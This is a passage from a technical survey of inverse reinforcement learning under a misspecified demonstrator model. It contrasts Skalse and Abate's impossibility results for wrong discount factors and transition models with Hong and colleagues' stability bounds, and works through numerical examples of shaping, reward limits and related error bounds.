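The theorem also shows little that is specific to misspecification. Skalse and Abate note that a learner with finite data sees only an approximation of the demonstrator's policy, which is also a perturbation. Even with a perfect model, a learner would need to observe about 160,000 choices for a true frequency of 50.25% to be two standard errors above 50%, and no method can do much better when the demonstrator's choices reveal so little.

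The theorem also does not apply to a person who is indifferent about some things and cares about others. The rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) rank A and B in opposite orders, but their STARC distance is only 0.009 because both put C far below the other two. A small model error at near-indifference can produce a large STARC distance only if the person is almost indifferent about everything in the environment.

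Getting someone's preferences backwards does little harm if they barely care about the outcome, but a learner that doesn't know the noise level can't tell whether they barely care, because it can infer only the product of β and the reward. Someone choosing a pension fund may have a great deal at stake but understand the options so poorly that they choose almost at random. If one fund is better by 100 and β is 0.0001, the person chooses it 50.25% of the time, exactly as often as someone with β = 1 for whom it is better by only 0.01. A slight pull towards whichever fund comes first in the list could then reverse the inferred preference, at a real loss of 100. A wrong noise level doesn't affect the ranking of policies, which is reassuring for most purposes, but it also means that nearly random behaviour is no evidence of low stakes.

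Unlike the undetectable biases described in the previous section, this kind of failure comes with a warning. A learner can see that someone's behaviour is close to random, and it can calculate the norm of the canonical reward it infers.

### Limits that restore stability

The trivial reward in the proof adds nothing to the canonical reward, so the remedy is a minimum size for the canonical reward itself. Let a and b be two canonical rewards with norms of at least m. If d is the STARC distance between them, expanding the square gives

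‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 4‖a‖‖b‖d²

The first term on the right can't be negative, and ‖a‖‖b‖ is at least m², so

d ≤ ‖a − b‖ / (2m)

This bound is exact for two opposite rewards of norm m.

A bound on parameter error can therefore give a guarantee about decisions, as long as the reward is large compared with the error. If the learner infers a canonical reward of norm N and knows that its ℓ2 error is at most e, with e less than N, then the angle between the true and inferred rewards is at most arcsin(e/N). In the earlier example with worths of 8, 6 and 0, the error is 2.0 and N is 3.9, so the STARC distance is at most 0.27. Its actual value is 0.06. The guarantee is loose, but it rules out anything close to a reversal and holds without assuming a minimum size for the true reward.

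A minimum norm isn't enough to make a model separating, because different rewards can also produce almost the same behaviour when choices are nearly certain. Someone with reward (20, 0, 0) and someone with reward (20, 10, 0) both choose A more than 99.99% of the time, yet the STARC distance between their rewards is 0.26. With larger rewards, the distance can be as much as 0.87 for two people who almost always choose A, since their behaviour reveals almost nothing about how they rank B and C. As rewards grow, the Boltzmann-rational model approaches the optimality model, in which behaviour depends only on which action is best.

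So the canonical norm also needs an upper limit M. For a single choice among k options with β = 1, no option then has a probability below

τ = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)e^(√2·M))

The canonical reward is the list of log-probabilities minus their average. If two policies are δ apart in ℓ2 distance and no probability is below τ, their log-probabilities are at most δ/τ apart. Combining this with the previous bound gives

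d ≤ δ / (2mτ)

With three options, m = 1 and M = 3, the lowest possible probability is about 0.7%, and the STARC distance is at most 70 times δ. A model error of 0.001 then causes a reward error of at most 0.07. Lowering m from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by ten. Raising M from 3 to 6 multiplies it by about 70, so very strong preferences weaken the bound much faster than weak ones do.

A similar result holds for sequences of decisions. It applies to any continuous model that gives two rewards the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution, as both noisy models do. The canonical rewards with norms between m and M form a closed and bounded set, and so do the pairs of them that are at least ε apart. The gap between the two policies is continuous and positive for every such pair, so it has a positive minimum over the set. For any ε, there is therefore some δ such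 that a model error below δ keeps the reward error below ε. The argument doesn't show how small δ must be, and in a large environment δ could be too small to be useful.

These limits fit the more lenient definition in which Skalse and Abate require robustness only on a set of likely rewards. Suppose the worths of three options are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, in units where β = 1. The canonical norm is then below 0.1 with probability 0.5% and above 3 with probability 1.1%. If the learner also keeps its answer within these limits, and some reward within them fits the behaviour, the bound of 700 times δ holds with probability of about 98%. Keeping the reward error below 0.1 would still require a model whose policies are within 0.00014 of the truth, far more accurate than any model of human behaviour. This is the worst case, and most biases would do much less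 damage.

The limits amount to assuming that the demonstrator's choices are neither nearly random nor nearly certain throughout, and whether that is reasonable depends on the person and the task. They don't help a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model, because Skalse and Abate's negative results about those errors don't depend on near-indifference.

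## Why can a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model matter so much?

Many very different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well under the discount factor and transition model that the learner assumes. If either of these is slightly wrong, some of those rewards make completely different policies optimal. The resulting error can be severe unless something limits how large the rewards can be. This is the main reason Hong and colleagues reach such different results from Skalse and Abate about the same two mistakes.

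### Two results that seem to conflict

Both mistakes are common. Hong and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people underestimate the effects of inertia and overestimate their control over chance events, so they plan with the wrong transition probabilities. People also give too much weight to rewards that come soon, which resembles planning with too low a discount factor. The learner rarely knows which transition probabilities or discount factor a person plans with. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates.

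Hong and colleagues consider a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model but plans with transition probabilities P* or a discount factor γ*, where the learner assumes P̃ or γ̃. There are k actions, and all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities in P* and P̃, and let Δ_P be the largest of these sums. Corollaries 4 and 5 of the paper limit the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits:

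Wrong transitions: KL ≤ 2k R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

Wrong discount factor: KL ≤ 2k R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both limits go to zero as the mistake does. Together with the paper's stability theorem, this implies that the error in the reward parameters also goes to zero.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 applies to any demonstrator model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor, which includes all three standard models. If the learner assumes γ₁, the demonstrator uses a different γ₂, and the demonstrator's actions affect the next state, then no STARC distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. Theorem 5 gives the corresponding result for transition models whose predictions don't change under S'-redistribution, and it applies even if the assumed and actual transition models differ for only one action in one state.

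A STARC distance of 0.5 is very large. A learner that concluded that the demonstrator cared about nothing would do as well.

### An unpleasant course with a large payoff

Skalse and Abate explain the discount result with a three-state environment where the demonstrator can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one. For example, suppose a person can start a job at once, which earns 0, or take a course first, and they take the course 73% of the time. With β = 1, the course is worth 1 more to them than starting at once. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can explain this behaviour with any of the following rewards.

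| Reward for taking the course | Reward for finishing it | Total value at γ = 0.95 | Total value at γ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −94 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −189 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The second and third rewards differ from the first by shaping terms of size 100 and 200. At a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff of 100 one step later exactly cancels a loss of 95 now. At 0.94, the same payoff is worth only 94 now, so the course of action loses 1 in value for each 100 of payoff. The person is then indifferent under the second reward and prefers to start work at once under the third.

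Reversing a preference of size 1 takes a shaping term larger than 1/|γ₁ − γ₂|. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9499, the term must exceed 10,000, but the reversal can be just as complete. Theorem 4 allows rewards of any size, so a more accurate discount factor never rules out a reversal.

### A slippery grid

For transitions, Skalse and Abate use a grid on which the demonstrator can choose to go up, down, left or right. The edges wrap around, as in Pac-Man. Under one transition model, every move succeeds. Under the other, the grid is slippery, so a demonstrator who chooses to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and likewise for the other directions.

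Skalse and Abate give two rewards that are equivalent on the slippery grid but opposite when moves are reliable.

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

Under both rewards, choosing right on the slippery grid earns an average of 1, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing left earns an average of −1 and choosing up or down earns 0, so no behaviour on this grid can distinguish the two rewards. When moves are reliable, though, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second.

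These two transition models are very different, but a small difference can cause the same problem. Suppose the learner assumes that moves never fail, when 2% of them slip diagonally. Diagonal moves never happen in the learner's model, so the learner can assign them any reward. It could give −99 to diagonal moves to the right and 99 to those to the left, instead of 1 and −1. With slips, choosing right would earn 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1 on average instead of 1, and choosing left would earn 1 instead of −1.

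### Why this always happens

In their proofs, Skalse and Abate construct a reward R† that has no effect on behaviour under one discount factor or transition model but ranks policies under another. For discounting, R† is a shaping term γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s), which has no effect on behaviour at γ₁ but, for a suitable Φ, does at other discount factors. For transitions, they take a state and action for which the two models differ and choose rewards for the possible next states that average 0 under one model and 1 under the other. This is always possible because the models assign different probabilities to those states.

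Adding any multiple of R† to a reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged under the first set of conditions. R† and −R† therefore give the same predicted behaviour there, but under the second set they rank policies in opposite orders and the STARC distance between them is 1. A learner given this behaviour must infer the same reward whether the true reward is R† or −R†, so the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

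In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that for every true reward, there is another reward that fits the same behaviour but differs greatly from the true one under the changed conditions. Assumptions about the true reward therefore don't help on their own, because the learner could still choose the other reward.

### Three discount factors

Theorem 4 involves the demonstrator's discount factor, the learner's, and a third used to compare the true and inferred rewards. The theorem holds for any choice of this third factor, but whether the error in the inferred reward comes from the learner's model depends on that choice.

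| Demonstrator's γ | Learner's assumed γ | γ used for comparison | Can a preference be reversed? | Would correcting the learner's γ prevent this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | No | Nothing to correct |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | Yes | Nothing to correct |

The second row is a clear case of harm from a wrong model. Suppose the person simply enjoys the course, so the first reward in the earlier table is correct. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 could instead infer the third reward, which favours starting work at once under the person's own discount factor. Assuming 0.94 would prevent this mistake.

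In the third row, even a learner with the correct model of the person could go wrong, because the person's behaviour at 0.94 doesn't reveal how they would rank their options at 0.95. In the last row, there is no model error. The learner infers a reward that is right for the conditions in which it observed the person, but someone then uses that reward in slightly different conditions.

The theorems therefore reflect ambiguity that matters only under changed conditions as much as they reflect error from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness also requires the learner to be accurate when its model is right. If the comparison uses a discount factor different from the learner's, the learner fails this requirement, which is enough to complete the proof. The demonstrator's actual discount factor matters in the proof only when the comparison uses the learner's discount factor.

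Hong and colleagues also point out that a learner may not know where people will use the inferred reward, and that some environments amplify small disagreements between two rewards. They therefore measure the error in the reward parameters instead of the loss from acting on them.

### A reward that needs no discount factor

For the second row, one rule for choosing among the rewards that fit removes the error completely. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that produce a policy π under the maximum causal entropy model, setting the free function v to zero leaves

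r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

Neither the discount factor nor the transition model appears in this formula. The demonstrator's true reward differs from this one only by shaping and redistribution under their own discount factor and transitions, so under those conditions the two rank all policies identically. A learner that always chose this reward could assume any discount factor and still have a STARC distance of zero in the second row. (This requires observing the policy exactly.)

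Skalse and Abate consider whether a learner's way of choosing among equally good explanations could avoid their negative results, and argue that it can't make much difference. Their argument depends on requiring the learner to be accurate when its own model is right. This is the situation in the last row, where the comparison uses a discount factor that neither the demonstrator nor the learner uses. The requirement seems too strict for someone who only wants to know how the demonstrator ranks policies in the environment where the demonstrator was observed.

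However, α log π does little more than restate the behaviour. If a road closes or a price changes, this reward is still highest for whatever the person used to do, whether or not it still makes sense. People usually infer rewards so that they can still use them when conditions change, and for that purpose the last two rows matter.

### How large the distortion can be

Any other reward that fits the behaviour at γ₁ adds a shaping term to α log π, apart from redistribution. This term splits into two parts:

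γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂, so only the last term can change the ranking of policies. If Φ always lies between −B and B, this term distorts the reward by at most |γ₁ − γ₂|B per step. In the course example, capping the size of the payoff for finishing at 10 would limit the distortion to 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of size 1.

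A limit on the rewards also limits Φ. Here Φ is the negative of the inferred reward's soft value function, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the inferred rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, then B is at most R_max/(1 − γ₁), so the distortion per step is at most

R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / (1 − γ₁)

For discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, this is 0.2 R_max. For 0.99 and 0.98 it is R_max, the largest reward, although the discount factors still differ by only 0.01. The demonstrator looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This number falls from 20 to about 17 in the first case, but halves from 100 to 50 in the second.

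The limit on the distortion also gives a limit on the STARC distance. The step that finds the canonical reward is an orthogonal projection, so it can't make the distortion larger. If the reward table has N entries and both canonical rewards have a norm of at least m, the bound from the previous section gives

d ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| B √N / (2m)

For a wrong transition model, a similar calculation bounds the distortion by R_max Δ_P/(1 − γ) per step. The bound covers redistribution as well as shaping, because bounded rewards limit how much reward can move between possible next states. In the slippery-grid example, where the chance of slipping was 2%, reversing a preference of size 1 required rewards of 99.

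These limits apply to the inferred reward when the comparison uses the demonstrator's own conditions, as in the second row of the table, so a learner can enforce them by refusing to infer extreme rewards. In the third row, the limits have to apply to the demonstrator's true reward, which the learner can't control. A person who really does endure something very unpleasant for a very large payoff will rank their options differently after a small change in the discount factor.

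### Checking the corollaries

The proofs of Corollaries 4 and 5 contain a harmless error. They limit the soft value of a state to R_max/(1 − γ), but soft values include the bonus for randomness, so with k actions the limit should be (R_max + log k)/(1 − γ). For five actions, γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the correct limit is about 52 instead of 20. The missing amount, log k/(1 − γ), is the same in every state. Subtracting it from every soft value lowers all action values equally, so the policy doesn't change. The remaining values satisfy the published limit, so the corollaries are still correct.

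The unnecessary factor k comes from a step in which Hong and colleagues replace a weighted average of k differences with a sum. Without this step, the proof limits the KL divergence to 2η if no action value is wrong by more than η, and the softmax inequality given earlier limits it to η²/2. For a wrong discount factor, the proof gives

η = R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

The next table compares the bounds for five actions, R_max = 1 and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95.

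| Demonstrator's γ | η | Published bound on KL | Bound without k (2η) | Quadratic bound (η²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 3.33 | 33.3 | 6.67 | 5.56 |
| 0.949 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.077 |
| 0.9499 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.0008 |

All three bounds are almost useless in the first row. Even a KL divergence of 5.56 allows a total variation above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The bounds assume the worst case, in which the mistake affects every future step in the most damaging way, so actual divergences can be far smaller. In the last row, the quadratic bound is about 500 times lower than the published one.

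### Why the two results are compatible

For a fixed reward, the corollaries limit how much a wrong discount factor or transition model changes the behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the reward inferred from behaviour. A small change in behaviour is guaranteed to produce a small change in the inferred reward only if the learner's model is separating.

Hong and colleagues get separation by assuming that the log-likelihood has a curvature of at least c > 0. With the quadratic bound, the reward error is then at most η/√c for unlimited data. The log-likelihood doesn't curve at all in the direction R†. If the family of rewards contains R†, c is zero and the bound on the reward error is infinite, which is consistent with Theorems 4 and 5.

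In the course example, the effect of a slightly wrong discount factor depends on the family of reward functions the learner considers. If the learner has to infer both the reward for taking the course and the payoff for finishing it, it can infer only their discounted total. It can lower the first by 95 and raise the second by 100 without changing the fit. If the learner instead knows that the reward for taking the course is 0 and that starting work at once is worth 5, the only unknown is the payoff θ. A person with γ = 0.94 compares 0.94θ with 5. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 infers a payoff of (0.94/0.95)θ, which is only about 1% too low.

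The bounded rewards in Hong and colleagues' setup limit the effect of a model error, as the previous calculation shows, but they don't identify the reward. Curvature makes the error in the parameters shrink to zero as the discount factor or transition model becomes more accurate.

### The cost of restricting the rewards

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results. In the longer paper they suggest letting the reward depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. No two such rewards differ by redistribution alone, so the proof of Theorem 5 no longer works. The diagonal moves on the grid would no longer be a problem, because the reward could depend only on the direction the person chose.

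Skalse and Abate note, however, that shaping and redistribution can still combine within this family to add γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) to the reward, where S' is the random next state. The expected value of Φ depends on the transition probabilities, so a learner with the wrong probabilities can still infer a badly wrong reward.

For example, suppose a person can apply for a job, and the learner assumes that an application succeeds 90% of the time when the true figure, which the person knows, is 89%. Not applying is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Two possible reward functions depend only on states and actions. Under the first, the person gets 1 from applying and nothing from the job. Under the second, the person loses 179 by applying and gains 200 from the job. At a success rate of 90%, applying is worth 1 under both, so the learner can't distinguish them. At 89%, applying is still worth 1 under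 the first but −1 under the second.

Skalse and Abate mention a more drastic option, which is to allow a reward for only a single transition. This rules out pure shaping, though some different rewards remain equivalent if certain transitions are impossible. In the course example, a reward of 0.95 for taking the course and one of 1 for finishing it predict the same behaviour at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.94 their values are 0.95 and 0.94, so confusing them does little harm. The drawback is that this restriction excludes anyone who cares about two things, such as enjoying a course and getting a qualification.

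Skalse and Abate stress that restricting the possible rewards to a family helps only if the true reward is in that family and the learner always answers from it. They also warn that inference may not be robust even within a restricted family. The Boltzmann-rational model ranks policies exactly right only if the demonstrator differs from it at most in noise level. Within a restricted family, a wrong transition model therefore preserves the ranking only if, for each reward in the family, it has the same effect as a change in noise level. This would be quite a coincidence, and Skalse and Abate conclude that restricting the rewards leaves the overall picture mostly unchanged.

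That conclusion is too pessimistic for a learner that only needs to be approximately right. The argument about noise levels concerns an exact match between rankings, which almost any mistake would prevent. Limiting the size of the rewards keeps the distortion small when the mistake is small enough, though it doesn't give an exact match. Skalse and Abate's objection about the true reward is harder to answer, because behaviour in a single environment can't show whether someone's preferences are moderate or consist of huge losses and gains that nearly cancel.

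### Varying the delay

Observing different kinds of choices can provide the missing information. Suppose the person has a discount factor of 0.94, loses 5 by taking the course, and gains 6 by finishing it one step later. They also choose whether to take a second course, which has the same initial loss but pays the 6 after ten steps. The first course is worth −5 + 0.94 × 6 = 0.64 to them, and the second is worth −5 + 0.94¹⁰ × 6 = −1.77.

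A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 now has two equations for two unknowns, and it infers a loss of 5.87 and a payoff of 6.86. Both are about 15% too large, but the learner can no longer add 95 to the loss and 100 to the payoff, because the result would not fit the second choice. The error stays proportionate even with no limit on the rewards, and it shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches 0.94.

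The delays should be clearly different, because the learner finds the payoff by dividing the difference between the two courses' values by the difference between their discount multipliers. Any other error in the difference between the values is multiplied by about 3 for delays of one and ten steps, but by about 21 for delays of one and two steps. Cao and colleagues' proof that observing someone under two discount factors can identify their reward has the same practical limitation. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 and a delay of one step, the error would be multiplied by 100, so an error of 0.01 in the difference between the values would shift the inferred payoff by 1.

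## What bounds hold when the reward is not limited to a few parameters?

Hong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply if the reward can be any function of state and action, because shaping then makes the curvature c zero. The maximum causal entropy model still allows useful bounds, because it gives an explicit formula for the reward.

### Reading the reward off the policy

As Cao and colleagues showed, the rewards that produce a policy π are

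r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

Here V is the soft value function. It can be any function of the state, so behaviour reveals log π but gives no direct information about V.

The reward is inferred from the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, so the error in the reward depends on the ratio between the learner's estimate of a probability and its true value. In each row below, the learner's estimate is too high by 0.009.

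| True probability of an action | Learner's figure | Shift in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.02α |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.09α |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.64α |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30α |

### The exact cost of a wrong model

Cao and colleagues assume that the model is right, but their formula also shows what happens when it is wrong. Let r* be the true reward, π̃ the policy that the assumed model predicts for r*, and π* the demonstrator's actual policy. The learner applies the formula to π*, whereas r* satisfies it with π̃. Subtracting one from the other gives

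r̂(s,a) − r*(s,a) = α log(π*(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) + U(s) − γ E[U(s')]

where U is the difference between the two functions V. The terms in U are potential shaping, so they don't affect the ranking of policies in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator. The rest of the error is α times the log of the ratio between actual and predicted probabilities.

If the absolute value of this log never exceeds η, the inferred value of any policy is off by at most αη/(1−γ), apart from a constant shared by all policies. A machine that optimises the inferred reward loses at most 2αη/(1−γ). This bound holds even when the model is wrong, and it doesn't require curvature or a short list of parameters. But the predicted probabilities must be accurate in relative terms for every action in every state, including actions that people almost never take.

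The person who picks at random in 1% of choices shows how demanding this is. With α = 1 and a true gap of 8, they choose option B 16 times as often as the model predicts. The log of that ratio is 2.8, which accounts for nearly all of the error in the inferred gap.

The logarithm is part of the assumed model. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the formula to demonstrators who maximise reward minus some other strongly convex penalty on the policy. Changing the penalty changes the reward implied by the same behaviour. If a demonstrator picks A over B 60% of the time, a penalty equal to the sum of the squared action probabilities implies a reward gap of 0.40 between the two options, and the entropy bonus with α = 1 implies 0.41. If they pick A 99% of the time, the gaps are 1.96 and 4.60. A learner therefore can't use choices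 near 50% to determine which model is right, even though the two models imply very different reward gaps when preferences are strong.

### Rare actions, unseen states and the free function

A lower limit on the action probabilities keeps their logarithms bounded, as in the earlier STARC bound, but real behaviour often has no such limit. Drivers practically never swerve into oncoming traffic, for example, and the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping estimated probabilities to keep them away from zero. This makes the reward finite, but how bad a never-taken action looks depends on the clipping level. Lowering the level from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes the action look worse by 2.3α.

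The data also have to cover the states where the inferred reward will be used. In a state the demonstrator never visits, the learner has no evidence about log π. Errors in rarely visited states are harder to notice, because they hardly affect an average over the data. If log π is off by 3 only in states that make up one visit in a thousand, the root-mean-square error is about 0.09, but a machine acting on the inferred reward might spend most of its time in those states.

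Finally, the learner needs a convention that fixes V, such as assuming that doing nothing earns zero reward in every state. Cao and colleagues point out that some maximum entropy methods take π to be proportional to exp(r). This amounts to assuming that V is constant, and so that the demonstrator cares only about the next reward. A wrong convention adds only a shaping term to the inferred reward, so it matters only if the transitions or the discount factor change.

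### An explicit bound

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* derives a bound from these conditions, with α = 1. Its convention is that the average reward in each state, weighted by μ(a|s), equals a known number g(s). In the simplest case, all the weight is on one "anchor" action whose reward is known.

The method first fits an estimate û of log π. It then estimates the function Q that solves

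Q(s,a) = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_a' μ(a'|s') Q(s',a')]

and takes as the reward r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ_a' μ(a'|s) Q̂(s,a') + g(s). The resulting error satisfies

‖r − r̂‖ ≤ √C_μ · { ‖Q − Q̂‖ + (1 + γ√C/(1−γ)) ‖log π − û‖ }

All norms are root-mean-square averages over the demonstrator's states and actions. C_μ is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s), so it is large when the anchor is an action the demonstrator rarely takes. C is the product of C_μ and two other ratios. The first measures how well the data cover the states that someone following μ would visit, and the second measures how well those states cover the ones that follow the observed choices. The proof requires C to be finite and log π to be bounded.

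The value error ‖Q − Q̂‖ and the policy error ‖log π − û‖ are separate terms in the bound, so a learner can improve either step without changing the other. Only the policy error is multiplied by a factor of 1/(1−γ). When C = 1, its multiplier is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

To see where this factor comes from, suppose that doing nothing earns zero and leaves a person where they are. The learner overestimates the log-probability of doing nothing by 0.1 in every state at work and makes no such error at home. With γ = 0.95, the inferred V is then too low by 0.1/0.05 = 2 at work, so the inferred reward for going to work is too high by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Setting V to zero would remove this error, but the inferred reward for each step of doing nothing at work would then be 0.1 too high, and the discounted total of these errors would again be 1.9.

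A second theorem in the paper covers finite data. If every probability in the true and estimated policies is at least p, the policy error is at most √(2/p) times the square root of the average KL divergence between the two. This multiplier is much larger than necessary. For p = 0.001 it is 45, but it can be reduced to about 3. If x is the log of the ratio between true and estimated probabilities, the KL divergence is the average of x − 1 + e^(−x), and this expression is never less than x²/(2 + |x|). Since |x| is at most log(1/p), the multiplier can be √(2 + log(1/p)).

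Errors are larger when the demonstrator rarely chooses the anchor action. In one of the paper's simulations, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the number of observed anchor choices from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR, an older method that learns its values from anchor choices alone, then had a mean squared error above 4, while the error of the new method, which learns from all the actions, stayed below 0.5.

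As published, both theorems cover only errors in estimating the policy. The paper says that its inferred reward "need not equal the agent's structural reward" if the behavioural model is wrong. But the first theorem places no condition on where û comes from, so it can also bound the effect of a wrong model if the true reward satisfies the convention. For this use, π is the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward, and û is the log of the person's actual policy.

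For the inattentive person with a gap of 8, the theorem's bounds are nearly exact. If the learner knows the worth of B and infers that of A, the bound is 2.78 and the actual error is 2.77. If the learner knows the worth of A instead, the bound falls to 0.05, although the inferred gap is still wrong by 2.77. The error is now in the worth of B, which the person chooses once in 3,000 times under the assumed model, so it adds little to the average. The error in this norm can therefore be small even when the learner is badly wrong about the options that people avoid.

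### What a flexible reward hides

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accounts for a wrong model differently. It assumes linear rewards, which can represent any reward in a finite environment if each state-action pair has its own feature. The paper bounds the KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and those of the learned policy. With enough data, this is at most the divergence that remains under the best-fitting reward, plus a sampling term that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. The bound doesn't require data covering every state.

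The remaining divergence measures the failure to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. A completely flexible reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so for these policies the divergence is zero however wrong the model of the demonstrator is. With a narrower family of rewards, a poor fit might at least reveal that the model is wrong. The result allows for a wrong model when it bounds the error in behaviour, but for the reward it bounds only estimation error, because the parameter bound described earlier measures the distance to the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one.

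A more flexible reward also takes more data to infer. When the model is right and transitions are deterministic, the part of the curvature-weighted squared error that comes from sampling grows in proportion to the number of parameters that behaviour can identify.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a bound that does refer to the true reward. It limits how much a machine would lose by acting on the inferred reward in each of the observed environments. The bound allows misspecified demonstrators only if they act exactly as the model predicts for some nearby reward. Up to constant factors, the machine then loses at most the usual sampling error plus ε_mis, the most that the demonstrator loses in any of these environments. More demonstrations don't reduce ε_mis. The machine loses more in a new environment if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward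 that none of the observed environments reveal.

The bound covers the case of a wrong noise level, where the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. A wrong noise level causes a loss here, even though it left the ranking of policies unchanged in the earlier finding, because the machine also randomises its choices and the loss counts the bonus for randomness. For a single choice with a gap of 2 and α = 1, a demonstrator whose β is 10% too high causes a loss of 0.0019, and one whose β is 20% too high causes a loss of 0.0068.

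The bound covers only a narrow range of wrong models. The "nearby" reward must be very close in longer tasks. For an H-step task with α = 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the two sets of reward parameters may differ by at most 1/(H(H+1)) in the directions that behaviour can identify. With ten steps this is 0.009, so if the true parameter vector has length 1 and is fully identifiable, the error in the noise level must be less than 1%. The nearby reward must also be the same in every environment, but someone with mistaken beliefs about the transitions will often seem to have a different reward in each one.

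### A demonstrator who is supposed to be optimal

Cao and colleagues note that without the bonus for randomness, the optimal choice of action typically doesn't vary smoothly with the reward. The inferred reward doesn't vary smoothly with behaviour either. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, and the learner estimates how much more A is worth.

| How often the person picks B | Gap under the maximum causal entropy model (α = 1) | Gap under the optimality model |
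|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Never | No finite value | Anything from 0 upwards |

An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions, so choosing action B even once means that B is as good as action A. The set of rewards compatible with the behaviour therefore shrinks abruptly when an action that was never taken is taken even rarely.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, express this set as a formula. A reward makes the policy π optimal exactly when

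r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] − ζ(s,a) · 1[π(a|s) = 0]

for some V and some ζ ≥ 0. The indicator 1[...] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and ζ is how much worse an untaken action is than the best one. Metelli and colleagues then compare this set with the one that a learner gets from an estimated policy π̂ and estimated transitions P̂. For every reward r in the true set there is some r̂ in the estimated set with

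|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ ζ(s,a) · 1[π(a|s) = 0 and π̂(a|s) > 0] + γ |Σ_s' (P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)) V(s')|

The indicator term doesn't depend on how often the learner thinks the demonstrator takes the action. Metelli and colleagues limit ζ to R_max/(1−γ) when rewards are at most R_max in absolute value. This limit is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max, but it doubles if rewards can be as low as −R_max. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, one mistaken entry in the policy can shift a reward by 20.

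Metelli and colleagues use the theorem for estimation error, but it holds for any two policies and any two transition models. It therefore covers a wrong demonstrator model, where π is the optimal policy and π̂ is what a person with occasional slips does. Each kind of slip can then add its full ζ to the bound. A learner can avoid this by recording only the most common action in each state, provided an optimal demonstrator would take that action. Metelli and colleagues show that one correct action per state is enough to make the indicator term disappear. The converse guarantee, that every estimated reward is close to one in the true set, requires identifying all the actions the demonstrator takes.

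The transition term also covers a demonstrator who plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities. The theorem guarantees that some compatible reward is close to the true one, but the learner may choose another, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative result about wrong transition models.

Later papers adapt the bound. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the number of steps left replaces 1/(1−γ). *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the matching reward r̂ can fall outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Scaling r̂ down to fit this range at most doubles the error. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the bound to several agents acting together, keeps the indicator term, and applies the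 bound to estimation error.

### Declaring how imperfect the demonstrator is

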